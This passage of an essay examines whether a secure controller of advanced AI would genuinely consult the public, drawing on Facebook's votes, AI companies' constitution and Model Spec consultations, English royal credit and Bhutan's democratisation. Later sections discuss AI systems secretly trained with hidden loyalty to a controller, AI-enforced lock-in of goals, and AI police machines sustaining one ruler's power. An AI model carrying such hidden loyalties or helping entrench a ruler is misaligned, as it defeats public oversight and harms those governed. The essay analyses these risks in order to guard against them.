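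*Convergence and Compromise* suggests that few people today have the first attitude. Many would accept reflection only if it could not overturn their most important beliefs. Politicians, for example, choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong. People also might not act on advice from a wiser version of themselves. A man choosing a birthday present for his wife may suspect that after a thousand years of ethical study he would give the money to strangers, but he will probably still buy the present.

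The comparison with politicians is suggestive but imperfect, because a secure controller would have plenty of time and no voters. A politician has little time, and he would break a promise to voters if his advisers talked him out of the programme he was elected to carry out. Forethought gives no data on how many people would accept open-ended reflection, and busy people's current habits may be a poor guide to what they would do with unlimited leisure. Still, the cases in the last section support the comparison, since Catherine, Paul VI and the Cuban party all consulted people while keeping their most important commitments out of the discussion.

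This kind of ruler might consult the public often. A religious controller could ask believers how to honour God on other planets, and an environmentalist one could ask how many worlds to leave untouched. Those discussions could be free, well informed and able to change the ruler's plans. But they would fail the test of genuineness on his central values, because he would never ask whether God exists or whether an untouched planet is worth anything.

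A ruler with the first attitude might not consult either. *Convergence and Compromise* predicts that AI could let each person run billions of private reflections, each simulating millions of years of thought from a different starting point, and that AI will become better at ethical reasoning than any human. If there are moral truths to discover, a ruler who wanted to know them would then be in the same position as the ruler with the 90% surveillance system. The public's moral judgments would be evidence, as the bishops' were for John XXIII, but he would already have better evidence.

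The case for asking is stronger if there are no such truths. *Convergence and Compromise* argues that people who started from different values and reflected in different ways would then probably reach different conclusions, even if none of them made a mistake. The ruler's private reflections would all start from his own values or from alternatives he chose, and he would also choose the method of reflection. They could tell him what he would want on reflection, but his subjects might want something else. That difference matters a great deal to them, but it gives him a reason to find out what they would want only if he already cares about it, and a good enough simulation might then tell him.

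So as AI improves, a ruler's reasons for consulting real people come to depend on whether he thinks consultation matters in itself. He might believe that people have a right to take part in choosing their future even if he could predict their choice perfectly, just as someone might think a defendant has a right to speak in court even if the judge already knows what he will say. Neither better surveillance nor a better adviser would weaken that belief. But the ruler would already have to hold this moral conviction, and the argument from legitimacy was attractive because it seemed to give even rulers without such convictions a reason to consult.

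## What do AI developers' own consultations show?

The people who run AI companies are the closest thing today to controllers. Their users cannot vote them out, and they decide which values to train into systems that people use worldwide. Several of these companies have nevertheless asked the public how their systems should behave. An earlier Facebook consultation on privacy and site rules gave users more formal power than any of these AI consultations did.

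### Facebook's votes

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of service, and users protested so loudly that it withdrew the change and promised them a vote on future ones. According to DW's *Facebook to end user vote* (2012), a proposal went to a vote if it attracted more than 7,000 substantive comments, and the result was binding if more than 30% of active users took part. Facebook held three votes.

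| Vote | Users | Turnout | What voters chose | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | 0.32% | About 75% for the new rules | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 900 million | 0.04% | About 87% for the old rules | Treated the vote as advisory |
| December 2012 | 1 billion | 0.07% | About 87% against the changes | Adopted them and abolished voting |

None of Facebook's votes came near the threshold for a binding result. In December 2012, 668,125 people voted, but 300 million were needed (*Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy*, 2012).

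Facebook also applied the threshold unevenly. In 2009 most voters supported the company's proposal, and it said it would treat the result as valid despite the 30% rule, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reports that the company also said it would consider lowering the threshold. The threshold was still 30% in 2012, when most voters opposed the company and low turnout left Facebook free to disregard the vote.

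The company argued in its defence that voting had outlived its purpose. Elliot Schrage, its head of communications, wrote in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* that voting had given Facebook a way to hold itself accountable in 2009, and that regulators had since added "a new layer of accountability". He also said that Facebook had made dozens of substantive changes in response to more than 150,000 comments. If so, users may have had more influence through comments than votes. The low turnout also suggests that most users did not care much about the documents, although a critic at the Oxford Internet Institute called the June 2012 vote a farce and contrasted it with real elections, where people are told when and where to vote.

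### A public constitution for Claude

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a "constitution", which in 2023 was a list of principles for judging the model's answers. That year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research organisation, tested what would happen if the public wrote the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

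The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, but left out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add statements for others to vote on. They cast 38,252 votes but did not debate one another. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and proposals they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They rejected, for example, a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing.

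To choose among the statements, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by voting pattern, estimated the probability that a member of each group would agree with a statement, and multiplied the two probabilities. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8), just under the cut-off of 0.723. One with 99% and 50% support would score only about 0.5. This prevented a majority from imposing principles that a large minority disliked.

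Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's, but put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the AI accessible to disabled people. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories tested and did about as well at language and mathematics.

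The principles behind the version of Claude that Anthropic sold changed very little. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, released with the models in March 2024, reports that the company added one principle from the experiment, about understanding and accommodating people with disabilities. Most of the other principles were the same as in May 2023.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), which gives the reasons for the values the company wants Claude to have. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Gilad Abiri complains that the 79-page document never mentions the public experiment or includes any of its lessons. He thinks Anthropic ignored its own proof that the public could help write a constitution.

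The second half of his complaint may go too far. One of the public's main wishes was impartiality, and Anthropic says that under the new constitution Claude should draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal depth. But the company could easily have arrived at that principle without the public, so the match is weak evidence that the public had any influence.

### Meta's forums and OpenAI's grants

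Facebook's parent company, Meta, later began consulting people again, in a different form. In December 2022, it and James Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual-reality spaces. In October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave.

These "community forums" were Deliberative Polls, like the one in Zeguo, so they came closer to deliberation than a vote on statements does. Unlike Zeguo's officials, Meta promised only to take the results into account. It is hard to trace any particular feature of its chatbots to the forums.

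In 2023 OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to design and test ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave, and it later set up a small team of its own to continue the work. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that companies do not seem to have meaningfully adopted such methods, and finds no strong incentive for them to share control of their models.

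### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's next consultations, on its Model Spec, were more closely tied to a real decision. The Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reported in February that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some of the changes to the document. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise that followed in August.

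About 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed 5 to 20 prompts each. For every prompt, they ranked four answers and explained their choices. OpenAI had chosen the prompts and generated the answers. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and the participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

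The 80% figure partly reflects how OpenAI measured agreement, so it may overstate public support for the Model Spec. The company acknowledges that it had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules. People might also have disagreed more about prompts they had written themselves.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, describes one adopted change, which made clear that the models may write political material for a broad audience about any politician or party. It also describes two popular proposals that OpenAI did not adopt, one to allow more political content tailored to particular people and another to allow erotica for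 consenting adults.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for rejecting tailored political content. Participants judged one conversation at a time, so they had little reason to consider the effects of a campaign sending personalised propaganda to millions of voters. But the company could have explained this risk and asked them again. It did not show participants the final proposals, and it admits that a largely automated process "may not offer enough legitimacy".

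OpenAI also said that the more authority a rule had in its Model Spec, the less likely public input was to change it. Catherine II and Paul VI similarly reserved decisions on absolute rule and contraception for themselves, although OpenAI's highest-ranking rules include safety limits that most people would probably want it to keep.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that public feedback has led to many changes since the first version in 2024. Anyone at OpenAI can propose an amendment. The public can comment but has no vote on the final text, which a broad group of staff from different departments approves.

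### Research and consultation in 2026

Some exercises published in 2026 resemble consultations but do not feed into any decision. In January, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released about 15,000 criteria that OpenAI's 2025 participants had written or rated (*CoVal*, 2026). One participant wanted an answer about universal basic income to include examples of places that had tried it. The researchers offer the data for studying disagreement and comparing models, and stress that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's.

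Google DeepMind's main contribution was also research. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans to help divide imaginary budgets for AI safety. Each person tried three methods. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then joined the discussion in their place. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone. On a ten-point scale, average satisfaction was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single system.

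Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could discuss subjects that require private company information, which would let a company consult the public even about its secrets. But people could not check whether their agents had represented them well, or whether the company had told the agents the truth. Another weakness is that, in tests with simulated people, an agent had more influence over the budget if its owner told it to write longer messages or to be less cooperative.

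Anthropic's 2026 exercise was closer to a consultation. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups about what it means for an AI to be good. The company hopes they "might inform" Claude's constitution and training. Some scholars described how a mentor can act as an outside conscience, so researchers tested a tool that reminded Claude of its ethical commitments during a task. Claude misbehaved markedly less often in several internal tests, but the researchers do not yet know whether the reminder itself helped or only the pause to use the tool.

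These experts could exchange reasons with the company at length, unlike the 1,002 people who voted on statements. But Anthropic chose whom to invite, and it alone decides what to do with their advice. Lawfare notes that it is not yet clear whether outsiders will have any real authority to amend the constitution.

### Agreement without trade-offs

Participants in these consultations agreed with one another surprisingly often. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation among their voters, and most of OpenAI's participants agreed with the Model Spec most of the time. A long reflection might therefore be easier than people fear.

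An experiment by Anthis and colleagues suggests another explanation. They created AI agents to represent simulated people and had them write rules for large groups of AI systems working together. In 1,000 such discussions, the agents always reached agreement at the earliest possible moment. The researchers then gave agents a fixed budget to divide among four aims. For privacy, these were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and giving people ownership of their data. The agents disagreed much more, because more money for one aim meant less for another.

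Simulated people may be more agreeable than real ones, as earlier studies found, but real people could easily agree as readily. Nearly everyone wants a chatbot to be honest and kind, though they may disagree about what it should tell a dying man who asks whether he was a good father. Huang and colleagues left such conflicts for the model to resolve, and OpenAI acknowledges that its participants did not weigh one principle against another. A long reflection would consist largely of these conflicts, so the agreement reached so far is not much evidence of how it would turn out.

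### Participation washing

In 2020 the sociologist Mona Sloane and her colleagues warned AI developers against "participation-washing", which roughly means involving people in a project to make it look more democratic or ethical than it is. Critics have since made similar complaints about the companies' consultations. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) calls several participatory projects, including the public constitution, merely "consultative", because participants give input but have no power over the final model. It points out that Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles, although the company knew the two constitutions overlapped little.

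Abiri argues that publishing a constitution makes a company transparent but does not give it democratic authority. On his view, Anthropic could accept every suggestion it received and still lack the right to decide what the constitution says. He wants public institutions to write the principles, perhaps with citizens taking part directly.

The companies can reply that they have mostly been frank about what they were doing. Huang and colleagues presented their work as a test of a method, and OpenAI called its 2025 survey an early-stage experiment. Both published their data, which lets outsiders compare what people asked for with what they got. A company that only wanted good publicity would have had little reason to publish it. The companies can also argue that 1,000 people have no obvious right to decide for a model's other users, and that whoever releases a model must be able to refuse a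 popular but dangerous request.

These replies are fairly strong against the charge of deception, but they do not answer Abiri. The charge fits Facebook best, because it promised users a binding vote but set conditions that made such a vote practically impossible. Consultation can also mislead people without false promises. OpenAI introduced its survey by saying that no single institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone, and then its staff decided which proposals to accept. Someone who read only the introduction might think the public had more power than it did. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) found that hearing other people's experiences made unwelcome decisions seem more legitimate, so a company might also win acceptance without changing its decisions.

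### Applying the four conditions

The table applies the test of genuineness to the exercises that could have affected a company's decisions.

| Consultation | Value questions on the agenda | Dissent safe | Result not fixed beforehand | Result can change the aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's votes | Mainly privacy and site rules | Yes | Yes, but the threshold was out of reach | Not against the company's wishes |
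| Public constitution | Yes, for a chatbot | Yes | Mostly | One principle |
| Meta's forums | Partly | Yes | Yes | No clear change |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | Yes, in cases it chose | Yes | Mostly | Some changes, but least likely to the highest rules |
| Anthropic's 2026 dialogues | Yes, on character | Yes, for invited guests | Yes | Possibly |

Dissent is much safer in the companies' consultations than under most authoritarian rulers. A participant could call Anthropic's values foolish without losing her job or going to prison. The companies also let people discuss questions of value that never come up on Chinese hotlines, such as when an AI should be neutral and when it should take a moral position.

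However, the questions in these consultations were mainly about how a chatbot should treat its user. None were about whether the company should build more powerful systems or who should control them. Anthropic says its later conversations will cover the distribution of power, which would be closer to the subject of a long reflection. The documents under discussion also don't cover some important uses of AI. Abiri notes that Claude's constitution applies to the general-access models but not to some specialised ones, and Anthropic confirmed that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it.

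None of the companies clearly gave up something it wanted because the public persuaded it to, which would be the best evidence that its consultation was genuine. Anthropic gave up very little by adding a principle about disability. Facebook had a clear opportunity to give way to the public in December 2012 but abolished the vote instead.

### How secure are these companies?

AI companies are much less secure than the controllers in the argument from legitimacy. Their customers can switch to a competitor, and courts and legislators can restrict them. They also depend on employees who could easily find other work. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days.

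Governments can threaten them too. Abiri describes how the US Department of Defense demanded unrestricted use of Claude for all lawful purposes in February 2026. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never given an American company, and Anthropic sued.

AI companies have practical reasons to look responsible. OpenAI's Model Spec lists maintaining the company's "license to operate" as one of its three goals. If companies consult the public partly to keep the goodwill of customers, employees and governments, a secure controller who didn't need that goodwill would probably consult less.

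But insecurity can also discourage consultation. A company that let the public choose its model's values might lose customers to a rival that gave them whatever they asked for. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that even companies structured to protect the public interest have given in to pressure for profit from the firms that supply their computing power. A controller with no rivals or investors could give the public real influence without going out of business, so a secure controller might go further than AI companies have.

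Facebook gives a little evidence about which effect is stronger, because its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, was unusually secure for the head of a company. When Facebook abolished user voting, he controlled more than half of the shareholders' votes, so investors could not remove him. He had promised users a vote in 2009, when the company had 200 million users and faced a revolt over its terms of service. By the end of 2012 it had a billion users, and leaving had become harder because most of their friends were on the site too. Regulators were also supervising the company more closely, which was the reason Schrage gave for reviewing the voting system. His explanation may be true, but we would also expect to hear it from a company that no longer needed its users' approval.

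## Could a secure ruler bind itself to the outcome?

Facebook promised its users a vote when it needed their goodwill, then abandoned voting once it needed them less. A controller of advanced AI might likewise sincerely promise to accept whatever a world convention decides, and break that promise if he hates the decision.

Binding himself to the outcome is a commitment problem for the ruler. People can rely on a promise if someone would punish the promiser for breaking it, but nobody can do much to punish a secure ruler. Suppose that obeying an unwelcome result would set him back 30 points, judged by his present values. While he still needs engineers, soldiers and foreign suppliers, he would do better to obey, because some of them would stop working with him if he broke his word, and that would set him back 50. Once machines have replaced them, breaking his word would set him back only 5,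 mostly through embarrassment, and he would no longer have enough reason to keep it.

| | Cost of obeying | Cost of breaking the promise | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| While he depends on others | 30 | 50 | Obeys |
| Once he is secure | 30 | 5 | Breaks it |

So the promise is credible only for results he must deliver while he still depends on others. If his loss from breaking it falls steadily from 50 to 5 over ten years, it drops below 30 after about four and a half years. A month-long convention could finish well before then, but a reflection lasting decades could not. Even the convention's decisions would be at risk if they took ten years to carry out, because he could reverse them halfway through.

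The figure of 30 depends on the ruler's values staying the same. If the convention's arguments convince him, he loses nothing by obeying and needs no promise. The promise matters when the convention decides against him and he still disagrees. Pinochet was in that position in 1988, when he lost the vote and the rest of the junta refused to help him ignore it. A ruler with a strong conscience might keep his word anyway, but outsiders cannot tell whether he has one, and writers disagree about whether secure power would improve or ruin a ruler's conscience.

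### How English kings became creditworthy

Anyone who lends money to a king faces the same problem, since the king commands the courts and the soldiers. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes two ways a ruler can make his promises believable. He can build a reputation for keeping his word, or he can accept rules that prevent him from breaking it.

Medieval kings mostly repaid their debts because they expected to need another loan and wanted to protect their reputation. But several turned on their lenders when they found a more plentiful source of money. Edward I of England seized the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale, and Philip IV did the same to the Templars in similar circumstances. Kings also defaulted during major wars, because a ruler who may not survive the year cares little about his future credit. The seizures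 are the closer parallel to advanced AI, which would give a controller another source of nearly everything that rulers have needed from people.

The Stuart kings had neither a good reputation nor effective constraints. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 for one year at 10% interest. A year later he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They then received no interest for several years, and the Crown repaid them only in 1628. Judges offered little protection, because the king paid them and could dismiss those who ruled against him.

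After the revolution of 1688 removed James II, the new king, William III, needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan. Parliament could audit his spending, and he could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament also set aside specific taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s. William had given up discretion, but he could now afford a major war against France. Zeguo's party secretary described a similar bargain, saying he had gained power by giving some of it up.

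Historians dispute how much of this was due to the revolution. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, describes critics who find no sharp change in interest rates or property rights after it. He thinks the revolution did matter, mainly because Parliament began granting taxes for short periods. It gave William the customs revenue for six months at first and later for terms of up to five years, whereas James II had received most of his revenue for life.

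Cox measures the strength of this threat by the present value of the revenue Parliament could end, as a share of the king's annual income. For a king with permanent revenue *P*, revenue *T* that expires in *n* years, and discount rate *r*, the share is *T*(1 + *r*)^−*n* / (*P* + *T*). If his permanent revenue is 30, his expiring revenue is 70, and his discount rate is 10%, the share is 64% when the grant expires in one year but only 33% when it expires in eight. Cox estimates that the share rose from about 7% under James II to 69% under William. By 1695, tax receipts were more than double their earlier average, which suggests that Parliament granted money more freely when it could soon cut it off.

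The settlement lasted because both sides had reasons to keep it. William needed the money, and Parliament's supporters had already dethroned two kings. North and Weingast also think the uprising against Charles I would probably have failed if he had had a standing army, as the kings of France and Spain did. A controller with loyal police machines would have a standing army that nobody needed to pay. He would have no use for loans either, so Parliament's methods would work on him only if he accepted them before he reached that position.

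### The king who overruled his people to give them power

Bhutan's fourth king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, accepted constraints that hardly anyone was openly demanding. In 1998 he issued an edict that gave full executive powers to an elected cabinet, according to Mathou's *Bhutan* (1999). He also wanted the national assembly to be able to remove a king, himself included, by a two-thirds vote. Outlook India's *By Royal Decree* reports that most members seemed reluctant, but gave in after he told them the change would only make the king "answerable to the assembly and the people".

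In 2001 he ordered the drafting of a written constitution with an elected parliament. Every household received a copy of the draft in 2005, and from October 2005 until May 2006 the king and the crown prince discussed it at public meetings around the country. At one meeting, the crown prince went through the draft article by article with about 3,000 public representatives, according to RAOnline.

The public did not seem to want parliamentary democracy. Kinga, a member of the first elected Parliament, writes in *The Constitution* that people at every meeting worried about its introduction. The king reported that their main concern was that it was too early. He replied that a monarchy depends too heavily on one person, whose good intentions might change, and that the best time for reform was when the country was peaceful and increasingly prosperous. He had planned a referendum, but the government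 never held it because of concern that people would vote no. Officials later treated the meetings as a kind of referendum.

The king abdicated in December 2006. In May 2008 his son told the first elected Parliament that they were returning to the people the powers their forefathers had vested in the kings (Parliament of Bhutan 2008). Many members thought it improper to question a royal gift, but Parliament debated the draft constitution for three weeks and made some changes, including a ban on capital punishment. The constitution it adopted declares that sovereign power belongs to the people.

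The king bound himself and his successors, but not to the result of the consultation, since he gave up power by ignoring what people told him.

They may not have meant it, however. *The Monarch's Gift* (Bothe 2012) draws on interviews with 160 rural citizens and 37 members of the elite. People had come to associate criticism of the authorities with treason and prison, although as far as Bothe knew the state no longer punished it that way. Some households had to pay if they missed village meetings, so attendance was not always voluntary. When a king asks villagers whether they would like less monarchy, the safe answer is no. Bothe heard complaints in private, especially about unpaid labour for dignitaries. A referendum with a secret ballot could have settled what people wanted, but the king's government avoided one.

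The king may also have acted under pressure. Turner, Chuki and Tshering, in *Democratization by decree*, find most of the usual explanations of democratic transitions unconvincing for Bhutan, and Nepali Times' *Surprise and suspicion greet King Jigme* reported no domestic democracy movement and no discernible outside pressure. But Bothe points to criticism of the regime from abroad by about 100,000 refugees, mostly Nepali-speaking Lhotshampas who had fled after protests around 1990. She also notes that India increased its aid by half immediately after the drafting began. Many of the refugees were still in camps in Nepal during the consultation, and political exiles published a rival draft in 2006, as Freedom House's *Countries at the Crossroads 2007* reports.

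Even on Bothe's account, the king moved earlier and further than anyone was forcing him to. His worry that a good ruler might become a bad one, or have a bad successor, would make even more sense for a controller who expected to live for centuries. But a parliament can dismiss a king only if soldiers and officials act on its vote. An assembly with the legal power to dismiss a controller could not remove him if the machines still obeyed him. To bind himself as Bhutan's king did, a controller would have to give up control of the AI as well as his title.

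### Promises that AI enforces

AI might be able to enforce a promise. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could preserve a detailed set of goals and competently pursue them for millions of years, and perhaps much longer. MacAskill's sketch of an AI that permanently enforces a constitution relies on much the same mechanism.

While he still depended on others, a controller could put the military and police machines under AI systems that would carry out the convention's decision and refuse any later order from him to stop. In the example, his loss from breaking his promise would no longer fall to 5, because he would have no practical way to break it. This arrangement would still work when he needed nobody, unlike a parliament's power over a king.

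A secure ruler would need a reason to bind himself to the outcome. If there is a 40% chance of a result that leaves him 30 units worse off, binding himself carries an expected loss of 12. If engineers and foreign governments will cooperate only if he binds himself, he should agree when their cooperation is worth 20 to him, but refuse if he has waited until it is worth only 1. People who want a binding promise therefore have to ask for it while they can still withhold something he needs.

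Outsiders also have to be able to check the commitment. A controller could announce that his systems will obey the convention but secretly train them to obey him, which is the kind of hidden loyalty Hadshar warns about. Outsiders would need access to the systems and enough skill to detect this. The systems would also have to judge whether a convention was genuine, because otherwise the controller could rig it and still keep his promise. If "genuine" were left vague, the systems would in effect decide what counted as humanity's considered view.

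A ruler could also use the same technology to prevent reflection. If he was satisfied with his religion, he could order his AI systems to protect it for ever and to break up any meeting where people questioned it. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how a wide variety of goals could be preserved, and the mechanism doesn't favour open-minded ones.

Permanent enforcement could be dangerous even after an honest convention. If Catherine's deputies had reached a decision and machines had permanently enforced it, Russia might still have serfs. It would be safer for a controller to bind himself to a procedure than to bind everyone to the first convention's conclusions. For example, he could commit to holding another convention every twenty years and taking no irreversible steps without its consent.

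### Sharing power

Other people with enough power of their own could also hold a ruler to his word, and they might improve his values. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) uses simple models to estimate that about 10,000 to 1,000,000 people should hold power if the aim is a near-best future, assuming they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do.

Most of the models concern people with rare values. In one, a few powerholders are "bodhisattvas", who are strongly motivated to pursue the correct values, and a few are "rivals", who want the same resources for something incompatible. Everyone else cares little about distant galaxies, so these two groups divide the galaxies between them. The model equates the value of the future with the bodhisattvas' share. If each group makes up one person in 10,000, the model gives these results.

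| Number of powerholders | Chance of at least one bodhisattva or rival | Expected share of the possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

Adding people beyond that point hardly helps, because it adds new rivals as often as new bodhisattvas. It could even do harm if a single person were able to destroy most of the value in the universe. Forethought thinks this is rather unlikely, but when it adds such "destroyers" to the model, the best number of people is about 10,000.

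Another model concerns projects that everyone values a little. Suppose each powerholder values a unit spent on a shared project at a thousandth of a unit spent on his own favourite. If 1,000 of them contribute one unit each, each gets back as much value as he gives up (1,000 × 0.001 = 1), so a deal needs at least 1,000 powerholders. Forethought guesses that the number required could be anywhere up to about a million.

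Mutual criticism needs far fewer people. Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from moving from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred. A sole ruler may hear only from people and AI systems that depend on him, while even a few equals can tell him he is wrong. A controller who would never share power with a million people might accept thirty colleagues, so this may be the most achievable gain. They would have to spend time together and disagree. Thirty friends from the same company would probably share many blind spots, and Forethought warns that small groups who seize power are likely to have this problem.

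The results are very uncertain because they depend heavily on guesses, such as Forethought's estimate that between one person in four and one in a million is a bodhisattva. The models also leave out fairness, and according to the post, the best number is probably higher than their results.

They also do not show that the powerholders would consult anyone else. A million people is about one in 8,000 of those now alive. They could hold one another to a promise made to the public, or they could agree to break it. North and Weingast ask a similar question about why Parliament did not replace the king as the oppressor. Part of their answer is that anyone who wanted favours at public expense now needed the Crown, Parliament and the courts to cooperate. By this reasoning, a controller's colleagues would restrain him better if each could block a breach of the promise than if a majority could approve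 one.

### What outsiders could check

Colleagues, foreign governments and the public can punish a broken promise only if they notice it. Some features of a consultation would make a breach easier to notice, and people could ask for those features while the ruler still needs something from them.

*An independent agenda.* Zeguo's officials wrote the list of projects, and OpenAI chose the prompts its participants judged. A body that the ruler does not appoint could set the agenda instead, and publish every proposed question with its reasons for leaving any out. Outsiders could then check whether the agenda included the ruler's own power and favourite values. A discussion without them might still be useful, but it would not test the ruler.

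A ruler can promise critics safety and then punish them, as Mao did. Outsiders can learn more from what participants stand to lose by dissenting. They can ask who pays the participants, who controls their access to AI, and whether the ruler can find out how each of them voted. They can also check what has happened to the sharpest critics a year or two later. Some participants could live in countries the ruler does not control, if such countries still exist.

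A ruler could commit to publishing his reasons for each refusal. He could still refuse every proposal, but people could compare his answers and look for a pattern. They could also learn what kind of disagreement they have with him. If he says a proposal would cost too much, they can suggest a cheaper one, but if he says it conflicts with his faith, they know he isn't open to argument on the subject.

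*A date for reopening.* Catherine never recalled her assembly and faced no consequences. A fixed date would at least have made the failure obvious. William III faced a stronger constraint, because his customs revenue stopped unless Parliament renewed it. A controller's authority to take irreversible steps, such as sending ships to other stars, could also expire every ten years unless a new convention renewed it. If he could not override the machines that enforced the expiry, he could not keep sending ships without calling a convention.
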